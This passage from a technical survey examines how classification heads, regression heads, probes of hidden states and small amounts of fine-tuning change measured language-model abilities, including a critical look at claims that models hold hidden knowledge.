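A classification head's advantage over an untrained prompt may come from the labelled examples used to train it, since read-outs perform almost equally well on familiar sources when they receive the same training. Suppose a prompt scores 60% and a head trained on 10,000 labelled examples scores 82%. If the letter read-out reaches 81.6% after training on the same examples, only 0.4 of the 22 points can be due to the head.

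The PayPal project shows the effect of training on labelled data with the same head design. A released four-billion-parameter model, not yet trained on PayPal's sessions, identified whether a session belonged to the company's own engineering field with 81.5% accuracy. A model with the same backbone and type of head reached 91.0% after training on labelled sessions. Another language model produced the labels, so both figures measure agreement with that model.

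A system with a trained head can also do worse than a prompted model with no added training. On the 111 hard questions, an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B scored 61.3% when its answers were read from its letter probabilities, while a system with four billion weights and a trained head scored 36.9%. The second system used an older model and different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the head.

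If a head does well on new cases while the model stays frozen, the hidden states contain a signal that a head of that size can use. Training adapters alongside the head weakens this conclusion, because the training may have created the signal. A very large head may also do part of the task, so evaluators have to limit the head's capacity when they make claims about the model's ability. To attribute a gap to the written answer, an evaluator has to test text output with the same labels and the same freedom to change the model, then check whether the gap remains.

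### Models that see images

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, a small connecting layer translates them, and a language model uses the result to write an answer. Researchers can test the encoder alone and then the whole model on the same images.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) did this for six visual tasks. The table gives their results for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, connected to the language model Vicuna 1.5.

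| Task | Encoder read directly | Model's answer | Model's answer with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Choose the nearer of two objects | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match parts with the same use | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Match styles of art | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the object that differs | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

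Only the depth task, in the third row, involved training a head. For the matching tasks, the researchers compared the encoder's numbers at a marked point in one image with those at four marked points in another, and chose the most similar point. Since no head was trained for these tasks, labels can't explain the encoder's advantage on them. However, the researchers supplied the positions of the points and the rule for comparing them, while the full model had to find the points and work out the rule.

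The visual signal survived through most of the language model's layers but sometimes fell sharply in the last one. Adding trained vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned each of the three parts separately, with the same number of trainable weights and 5,000 examples per task. Training the language model helped most, which suggests it had not been using the information it received. The models also chose much the same letters when given a blank image, so a preference for certain letters may explain some of their errors.

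*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) includes a comparison that separates the effect of labels from the effect of the read-out. It tests LLaVA 1.5 7B on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes.

| Read-out | What they trained on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | nothing | 22.8% |
| Class name with the most probable tokens | nothing | 35.3% |
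| The same, adjusted for the name's probability without the image | nothing | 47.6% |
| Linear classifier on the last layer | the classifier | 77.1% |
| Written answer | the connecting layer | 85.7% |

Changing the read-out without any training doubled the score. The linear classifier added almost 30 points, and written answers did better still once the model was fine-tuned on the same labels. Without that last result, an evaluator might have concluded that text was the obstacle. The comparison between the classifier and fine-tuning isn't perfectly even, because fine-tuning changed part of the model while the classifier left it frozen.

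LLaVA had more trouble naming classes than telling them apart. It recognised 82.7% of images from classes that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only 3.0% from classes that appeared fewer than ten times. The encoder's accuracy showed no such pattern. LLaVA's hidden states distinguished the rare classes, but the model had seldom seen their names paired with pictures. The scoring also made the written answers look worse, because an answer had to contain the exact class name. A correct but broader word such as "dog" would not have counted.

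Training a model to name objects can damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that require recognising an object and knowing a fact about it, such as the region it comes from. Fine-tuning on ImageNet alone lowered LLaVA's score on them from 38.0% to 30.6%. Fine-tuning on a mix of ImageNet and the model's original training examples raised it to 49.8%.

Training also improves written answers in depth estimation. *DepthLM* fine-tuned vision-language models to write distances as text, and the models became as accurate as specialised vision systems without a new head or a different loss. The poor written answers on Fu and colleagues' depth task are therefore not caused by a limit of text as an output format.

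Newer models show a similar gap when they count. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained small classifiers on the hidden states of four models given images of one to nine objects. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the classifiers identified the correct count almost perfectly, even though the model sometimes wrote a wrong one. Pushing the hidden state towards the correct count made the written answers more accurate, while pushing it in random directions did not. The researchers had to know the right count to choose the direction, so this shows that the signal can affect the answer but not that the model could correct itself. Most of the images were simple drawings on a white background.

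*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on harder counting tasks, using real photographs that contained misleading objects, and every model scored below 50%. A hint about how to count raised accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 points. The read-out stayed the same, so the obstacle here was choosing the right way to count.

### Numbers from a head or written as digits

A regression head predicts a quantity, such as a rating or a running time, by turning the hidden state into one number:

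ŷ = h · w + b

Training a regression head usually minimizes the squared error, (y − ŷ)², which penalizes a near miss less than a wild guess. Ordinary text training doesn't make this distinction. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) points out that if the right answer is 1.0, the cross-entropy loss treats 0.9 and 0.1 simply as different tokens.

Averaging the numbers a model might write, weighted by probability, also recovers some of this lost information, just as it helped language-model judges separate close replies. Suppose the true rating is 4, and a model assigns probabilities of 0.40 to 2, 0.35 to 4 and 0.25 to 5. Greedy decoding outputs 2, for a squared error of 4. The weighted average is 3.45, for a squared error of about 0.3.

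Su and Lease compared written numbers, averaged numbers and several heads on six datasets, using models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their own head, which reads the hidden states of all the tokens several times, did best. Its correlation with the true values was 10.2% higher than that of the next-best method, which fine-tuned the model to make its averaged numbers accurate. Both methods learned from labels, so training on labels alone can't explain the difference.

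*Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) reports the opposite result. Its models were trained to predict how well neural network designs would perform. The rank correlation between predicted and true performance was 0.478 with a regression head, 0.717 with the same kind of head after rescaling the targets, and 0.800 when the models wrote their predictions as digits.

Much of the first head's trouble came from differences in the scale of the targets, which ran from 80 to 100 in one dataset and from 0 to 1 in others. A 10% error gives a squared error of 250,000 on a target of 5,000 but only 0.0025 on a target of 0.5, so training concentrates on the large targets. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) uses digits and cross-entropy because the size of that loss doesn't depend on the size of the target.

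The fairest comparison gives both methods the same features. In *Decoding-based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) took the same representation of the input and attached either an ordinary regression head or a small network that writes the number as digits. With proper tuning, the two were about equally accurate on standard tasks. The digit-writing head could also represent a distribution, such as one with two peaks, which a single number can't. Neither output is better in general, and a poor result from one regression head may reflect its scaling or design.

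### Output tokens and what a model learns to compute

A model can write a number from 0 to 999 by making one choice among a thousand tokens or three choices among ten digits. The number is the same either way, but the model has to learn a different task. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested the effect by training small four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers. They independently varied whether the question and the answer used whole-number tokens or single digits.

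All numbers were written backwards, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The model could then work out each digit of the answer without knowing the later ones. The table gives results for the five most accurate models of each type. The last column shows which digits of the answer a linear probe could find at the equals sign, before the model had written any of the answer.

| Numbers in the question | Numbers in the answer | Sums right | Digits found at the equals sign |
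|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% | Units only |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% | Units only |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | All three, the units less clearly |

The format of the answer determined which digits the probe could find, regardless of the question's format. Training rewards a model only for its next token. If that token is the units digit, working out the tens and hundreds early earns no extra reward, but if it is the whole number, the model needs all three digits at once. Predicting the whole number was also harder to learn, because an answer with two correct digits earned no credit.

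When the researchers wrote the numbers in the usual order, models that answered digit by digit did compute some later digits in advance where the first digit required it. In 347 + 268 = 615, for example, the first digit is 6 rather than 5 because the tens column carries a one. The probe's accuracy for the second digit rose from 11% to 29% with single-digit questions, and from 12% to 69% with whole-number questions.

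In the earlier comparisons, a poor read-out missed something the model had already computed. Here, the output format used in training affected the computation itself. A head attached at the equals sign would probably miss the tens digit in a model that gets every sum right, because the model computes that digit later. The failure would show that the digit is hard to decode at the equals sign, not that the model can't add.

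Large models differ in the same way. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 write multi-digit numbers as single tokens, while Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 write one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers into tokens. Another 83 compared models of both types without mentioning the difference. Nobody knows how much the difference affects their results, because large models read and write with the same tokens, and researchers can't vary the input and output tokens separately without training new models.

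## Probes of hidden states and the dispute over hidden knowledge

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's hidden states. The model stays frozen, so the probe can only use what those states already contain, whereas researchers who attach a classification head often train the model along with it. Probes have often given right answers where the model wrote wrong ones, and some researchers conclude that language models have hidden knowledge. Others reply that most of this knowledge already shows in the output probabilities, or that the probes rely on clues in the text.

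### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states distinguish true statements from false ones. The researcher runs each statement through the model, saves the hidden state h at one layer and one token, and labels it 1 for true or 0 for false. Logistic regression then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that bring

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h · w + b)))

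close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The researcher repeats this at every layer, chooses the best layer on a second set of statements, and reports the score on a third. If h has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 values to fit and can memorise a few hundred statements, so its score on the training set means little.

A probe can also do well on new examples by using a shortcut. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that learns to call "walk" a verb. It has learned a fact about the word without reading the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorising by giving every word a random label and training the same type of probe to predict it. The model can't have computed random labels, so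 any success belongs to the probe:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points, which makes it much better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech tagging were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

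*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe memorises a word list. A control is more informative if it targets a suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict which hidden states from a chain of thought produce the right answer when researchers copy them into another run of the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUC was higher than that of the controls by 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and by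 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B.

A probe's mistakes need checking too, because the model may not have made the same mistakes. *Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test with two new probes, each trained on half the data. If the model had stored a wrong count, both probes should usually have found it. They agreed on only 34% of the cases that the original probe got wrong, which suggests that the original probe was guessing.

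### Decodable information that the model may not use

A probe can decode information from a model's hidden states that the model itself may not use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other limits of the method, and later studies show how large the gap between what a probe decodes and what the model uses can be.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong number. In all five set-ups, a linear probe distinguished altered conversations from unaltered ones with an AUC above 0.98. The same probe was near chance at predicting which altered conversations would end in a wrong answer. A monitor built on it would detect an earlier error but not predict whether the model would recover.

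How closely a probe's accuracy tracks the model's also depends on which tokens are probed. *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used five tasks in which a model answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. At the tokens of the text being judged, the probe's accuracy barely correlated with the model's (Kendall's τ was −0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). At the output tokens, the correlation was 0.62.

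They then stopped information in the instruction from reaching any later token, which lowered both the model's accuracy and the information at the output tokens. Blocking it only from the text being judged had little effect on either. A probe that reads the input can therefore find a distinction that does little to predict how the model will answer.

### Scoring answers from inside and outside the model

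Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the claim of hidden knowledge a definition that researchers can test. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer:

K = pairs in which the right answer has the higher score / all pairs

An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

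Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. For Gemma 2 9B, the table shows three scores for each of six answers. Two of the answers are right and four are wrong, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Right or wrong | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
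|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | right | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above three of the four wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none. P(True) does better, although its tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as a failure. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. But it gives even its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability below 0.5, so with the usual threshold it would reject all six answers. This does not affect K, which depends only on the order of the answers.

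K resembles AUC, but AUC usually pools the answers to all questions, so a scoring method can get a high AUC by separating questions the model can answer from questions it can't. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true, which would make pooled results misleading. K compares only answers to the same question, so a signal that is the same for all of them cannot raise it.

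### The main experiment and its results

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about who someone was married to, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, or who wrote a book. Such questions have one right answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the model wrote one answer by greedy decoding and 1,000 more by sampling at a temperature of 1. Qwen2.5 14B graded the answers, and the researchers checked 1,080 of the grades by hand. The samples lacked the dataset's answer for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it to the list for those questions.

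They used three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For P(True), they compared the probabilities of only the two permitted letters, which avoids the fault that Guo and colleagues found in lm-polygraph. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had processed the question and a proposed answer.

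The probe learned from 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. Each question supplied that answer and a wrong one sampled at a higher temperature. Including questions the model couldn't answer might have taught the probe to recognise familiar topics, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

The probe had a higher K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, so a best external K of 0.50 would correspond to about 0.70 for the probe. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama's P(True) did well. P(True) was the best external score in every combination, so the models could recognise some right answers that they were unlikely to write.

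For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. The researchers' added answer let them test whether the model could recognise what it had failed to produce. In 9% of all questions, the model never wrote a right answer, but the probe ranked the added one above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% when the researchers counted only cases where the model gave the added answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so most of these answers were probably rarer than that.

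Such knowledge is hard to use. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, choosing the most probable sample answered 22.3%, and choosing the sample with the highest probe score answered 23.7%. When the right answer was added to the samples whenever it was missing, choosing by probe score answered 32.0% correctly. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on supplying right answers that were missing from the model's samples.

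### Probes compared with stated answers

Two years before the present dispute, Orgad, Toker and colleagues probed the tokens that contain a model's answer and reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. Later studies extended the comparison to multiple-choice tests and requests for software tools.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained linear probes to predict the right option from the hidden state just before the model answered. The table gives each model's accuracy and the change in percentage points when the probe's prediction replaced the model's answer.

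| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Change with probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Change with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ, age (stereotypes) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| BBQ, religion (stereotypes) | 79.6% | +0.7 | 67.6% | +10.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
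| ARC Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

The probe gained almost nothing on the science exams. Its largest gains came on tests with unusual rules for what counts as a good answer. In BBQ, for example, about half of the questions don't give enough information to decide, and the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option for 13% to 27% of questions, while the probe chose it for 38% to 51%. The probe may have learned from its labelled examples how often "undetermined" is right, in which case part of the gain reflects training on the test's conventions.

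Park and colleagues also edited the hidden states so that the model's choice followed the probe, and accuracy rose. This shows that the hidden states can be steered towards the probe's answer. It doesn't show that the answer came from the model, because the edit relies on the same labelled examples as the probe.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes to classify users' requests to an AI system by whether they need outside information, whether they need calculation or other processing, and whether they change something in the world, such as a booking. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right for 94.02% of 920 requests. When the model classified the same requests in words, after four examples, it scored 68.04%.

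Most of that 26-point gap can be closed without the model's hidden states. A simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences, trained on the same 1,600 labelled requests as the probes, scored 85.98%, which is 8 points below the probes. The probes' advantage was larger on 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a "Current Stock" report that already states the number of cables in stock. The probes scored 60.45% on these, and the best text classifier scored 38.64%. The hidden states therefore contained more information than the tested text features, but comparing the probes with the model's own answers overstates how much more. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the probe and the prompt had different kinds of access.

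### A misplaced threshold in a logic test

Villuri and colleagues designed their logic test to find out where an answer gets lost between the hidden states and the text. They used 30 forms of argument and wrote a version of each on 20 subjects. Most of the 600 false conclusions reversed a true one, and others swapped names or parts of the sentence. Each time, they trained the probe on 29 forms and tested it on the remaining one, so it couldn't succeed by remembering a particular form.

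For Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered YES to every conclusion, the logit margin had an AUC of 0.887 and the probe reached 0.964. The margin, which needs no training, therefore achieved about 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing. The margin averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model never answered NO.

| Way of getting the answer from Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
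| Written answer | 50.0% |
| Margin, with one fitted threshold | 81.0% |
| Margin, with the threshold at the median | 81.0% |
| Written answer after four solved examples | 81.4% |
| Written answer after up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning | 90.2% |
| Linear probe, no written reasoning | 89.8% |

Setting the threshold at the median requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are true. The solved examples worked in much the same way, moving the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the margin's AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. Written reasoning did better than either, presumably because it adds computation.

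The researchers then varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations that used answer words with ordinary meanings, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). So the threshold offset explains much of the variation between prompts. It has to be measured separately for each prompt, because thresholds from one wording gave only 63% to 83% accuracy with another. Zhao and colleagues' correction, which uses an input with no content, raised accuracy only to 55.9%. Training on human preferences did not create the offset, since the small base model already had one.

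The probe added less in larger models. Its AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.010 in the four-billion-parameter model and by 0.008 in the eight-billion-parameter model. Even so, it correctly classified 63% of the 82 conclusions that the four-billion-parameter model had misclassified.

Some of the probe's success came from the conclusions alone. With the premises removed, its AUC was still 0.817, because a reversed sentence often sounds less plausible than the original. When the false conclusion used the same words with their roles exchanged, the AUC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. The model must have used the premises there, although there were only 46 such cases.

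### A maze task without clues in the answer

The second test removed plausibility as a clue. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model is asked whether the ant ends at a stated position. Each false position was the true end of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone did not indicate whether the statement was true. A probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500.

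Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Villuri and colleagues conclude that there was almost no hidden answer to find. This is useful evidence that the method does not detect hidden knowledge every time a model fails. The result doesn't show whether the model could follow the path if it wrote down each position.

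For paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin's lead over guessing was less than half the probe's, so a new threshold on the margin would have recovered little. The study's main finding, that the output already contains most of what a probe finds, therefore depends on the task, even among the tasks it tested.

### Freely written answers that reveal their own quality

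Most earlier studies probed answers that the model had written itself. Villuri and colleagues repeated this design by having models write conclusions to the logical arguments. Two other language models marked the conclusions, and the researchers tested whether probes could predict the marks.

A classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, did better than the probes. On the four-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUC was 0.947 under strict marking and 0.970 under lenient marking, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. Adding the hidden states to the ten features did not help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so bad answers were recognizable from the text alone.

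The marking method could also create a false signal. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of answers as correct, while strict marking by the language models counted 5.5%. Keyword marks depend partly on how an answer looks, so a probe that has learned to detect an answer's appearance will seem to detect its correctness. Testing the probe on new forms of argument didn't expose this error, because keyword marks depended on appearance there too.

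### How much of the hidden-knowledge claim survives

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Adding a constant to every answer's score leaves K unchanged. They had also already compared the probe with the logit margin, because P(True) over two letters is a function of the margin m between them:

P(True) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

P(True) always rises with m, so ranking the answers by either one gives the same order, apart from rounding. The two groups made nearly the same comparison and got different results. In the logic test, the prompt contains everything needed to judge the conclusion, while Gekhman and colleagues asked models to recall obscure facts. The output may lose more information in recall than in logic. Villuri and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that most of the hidden knowledge in earlier work is already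 in the output logits.

The threshold objection applies more strongly to studies that compare a probe with the model's chosen answer. Park and colleagues fitted a separate constant for each answer option in their probes, which could correct for a model's preference for certain letters. Comparing the probes with option probabilities corrected for that preference would show how much of the 20-point gain on TruthfulQA remains.

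Gekhman and colleagues' external scores may also have been too weak. They define hidden knowledge as internal knowledge that exceeds every external score, but they tested only three external scores, and none was trained on labelled examples, whereas the probe was. Giving no credit for ties may have widened the gap further. In the Volvo example, counting the tie as half a success, as AUC does, would raise P(True)'s K from 0.63 to 0.69.

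A fairer external score would come from a classifier trained on many of the model's output logits, using the same labels as the probe. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) show that these logits can contain far more than the answer. They asked vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. The logits for "Yes" and "No" revealed little except things that affected the answer, such as blur in the image. But a larger set of top logits also revealed the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. Some of the knowledge that the three external scores missed may likewise be present elsewhere in the output.

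The more serious objection is that the probe could have relied on clues in the answer's text. The answers in Gekhman and colleagues' study were short names, so unfinished sentences are less of a problem than in the logic study. However, every right answer in the probe's training data matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature. The probe could therefore have learned to prefer names written in the dataset's style. The right answers the researchers added by hand were also in that style, so this shortcut could have raised the 9% figure. In the Volvo example, even a rule that favours answers sharing a word with the question would rank all eight pairs correctly.

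It is less likely that the probe merely learned to measure probability. The right answers in the training data were the ones the model was most inclined to write, so such a probe would have ranked an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples near the bottom. Researchers could test the remaining explanation by training a classifier on the same examples, using only the question and answer text, and comparing its K with the probe's. Until someone reports that comparison, the 40% gap is good evidence that a trained probe beats three untrained scores, but weaker evidence about how much the model itself knows.

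In a related control, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained one classifier on a model's own hidden states and another on a different model's, and had both predict whether the first model would answer correctly. When models succeed and fail on the same questions, the second classifier can do well without access to the first model. On questions where the models disagreed, the classifier trained on the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematics. This supports the idea that some factual information is specific to the model's own states, but the advantage is much smaller than the gaps in the probing studies. The measurements also differ, since this study predicted whether a model would be right, while the probing studies ranked several answers to one question.

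Behavioural tests can look for facts that a model has stored but fails to recall, without using a probe. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives a model text like the passage where a fact would have appeared in its training data, and checks whether the model can reproduce the fact. If it can, but fails on direct questions, the fact is stored and the model is failing to recall it. The method works on commercial models, although a model may also complete the passage by inference or by guessing correctly.

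In another setting, output confidence accounts for much of what probes find. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict a model's loss on the next token. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.549. It fell to 0.282 after controls for the probability of the model's top token and the size of its hidden state. Across 13 models, these controls removed an average of 57.7% of the raw signal. Comparing a probe only with chance may therefore make the hidden states seem to add information that the output probabilities already provide.

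The signal that remained after the controls varied greatly between models. The correlation was 0.313 in Mistral 7B but 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size. Gekhman and colleagues also found their smallest gap in a Llama model of this size, though they used an earlier version and measured factual knowledge rather than the prediction of text. Carmichael also had probes flag a fifth of the cases in question-answering tests. In seven of nine combinations of model and test, the probe caught errors that confidence missed, and these made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors. An evaluator who gets such a result on one model still has to test the probe again on each new model.

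## Fine-tuning and repeated sampling as tests of what was already there

A small amount of training can make a model succeed at a task it was failing. If the training was too little to teach the task, the model probably had most of the ability already. Researchers use this inference to look for unexpressed abilities without a probe. The inference depends on knowing how much the training could have taught, and on measuring the model properly before training.

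### How little training is enough

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits how many of a model's weights training may change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and one with all its weights trained. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95% of the gap. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

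The paper's explanation is that the trained weights encode how to reach knowledge the model already has. One hundred weights stored at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. That is far too little to store a subject such as algebra, but it may be enough to select a way of answering that the model has already learned.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained even fewer numbers. Their method adds a small change to each weight matrix W:

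W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the main directions of W itself, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v, which many layers can share. Training 13 of these numbers with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers, brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K's school maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, reached 83% with 13 numbers.

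Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as the text "Please reason step by step". An answer between 0 and 999 takes about 10 bits to store, so the 13 numbers could hold the answers to only about 20 of the 7,500 training problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. However, a short instruction can also describe a new procedure to someone who knows all its steps, so the result is better evidence that the model had the component skills than that it could already combine them.

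Reinforcement learning may need fewer trained parameters than supervised fine-tuning because its signal is narrower. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a whole worked solution, including many details of wording that don't affect whether the answer is right. In reinforcement learning, if the model makes four attempts at a problem and each is marked right or wrong, the marks contain at most four bits of information, all about correctness.

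The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain. Morris and colleagues report 76% for the untrained model in their text, but their results table lists 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for a smaller one, so the gain is either 15 points or about three. Their results on a wider set of six tests are more convincing. The average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when 13 parameters were trained and to 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were, so training 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the full gain. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen had already been trained on similar problems.

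### Measuring what the training taught

The number of trained weights sets only an upper limit on what a model learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to estimate the amount itself. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

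EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (average loss on new examples after training)

Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question. After 100 training examples, both give the right answer a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.07 bits. The first model reaches that level after a single example, so its excess description length (EDL) is about 0.9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100, and its EDL is about 46 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second learned about 50 times as much from the labels.

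A single example can be enough when the model only needs to know what the evaluator wants. The model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One solved example can show it which kind of reply to give without teaching it to add.

Donoway and colleagues tested the measure by shuffling the labels so that there was nothing to learn, and the EDL fell close to zero. In a second test, they taught a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication, which cut the information it needed for the later task by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, and finds that a few bits from one example are often enough to bring out much of a model's best performance.

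Learning a format can look like learning a skill on this measure, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. The measure also depends on the training method, and their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

Another check is to give weaker models the same training. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 reasoning texts written by DeepSeek-R1 gave the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct much of the performance of a reasoning model. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. The 29 texts were therefore not enough to teach reasoning to every model, although larger models may learn more from the same examples.

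Some training described as minimal still changes many parameters. Ward, Riechers and Shai used a rank-1 adapter, the smallest the standard method allows, to recover 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance that full fine-tuning gave the same 32-billion-parameter model. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, such an adapter has three million parameters, according to Morris and colleagues. That is enough to store a lot of new information, so the adapter's small size doesn't show that the ability was already there.

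### Starting scores that depend on the prompt

In 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a base model's reasoning without worked solutions. Many groups then tried the same with Qwen2.5 models. Whether the gains represent a new ability depends on how well the models could perform before this training.

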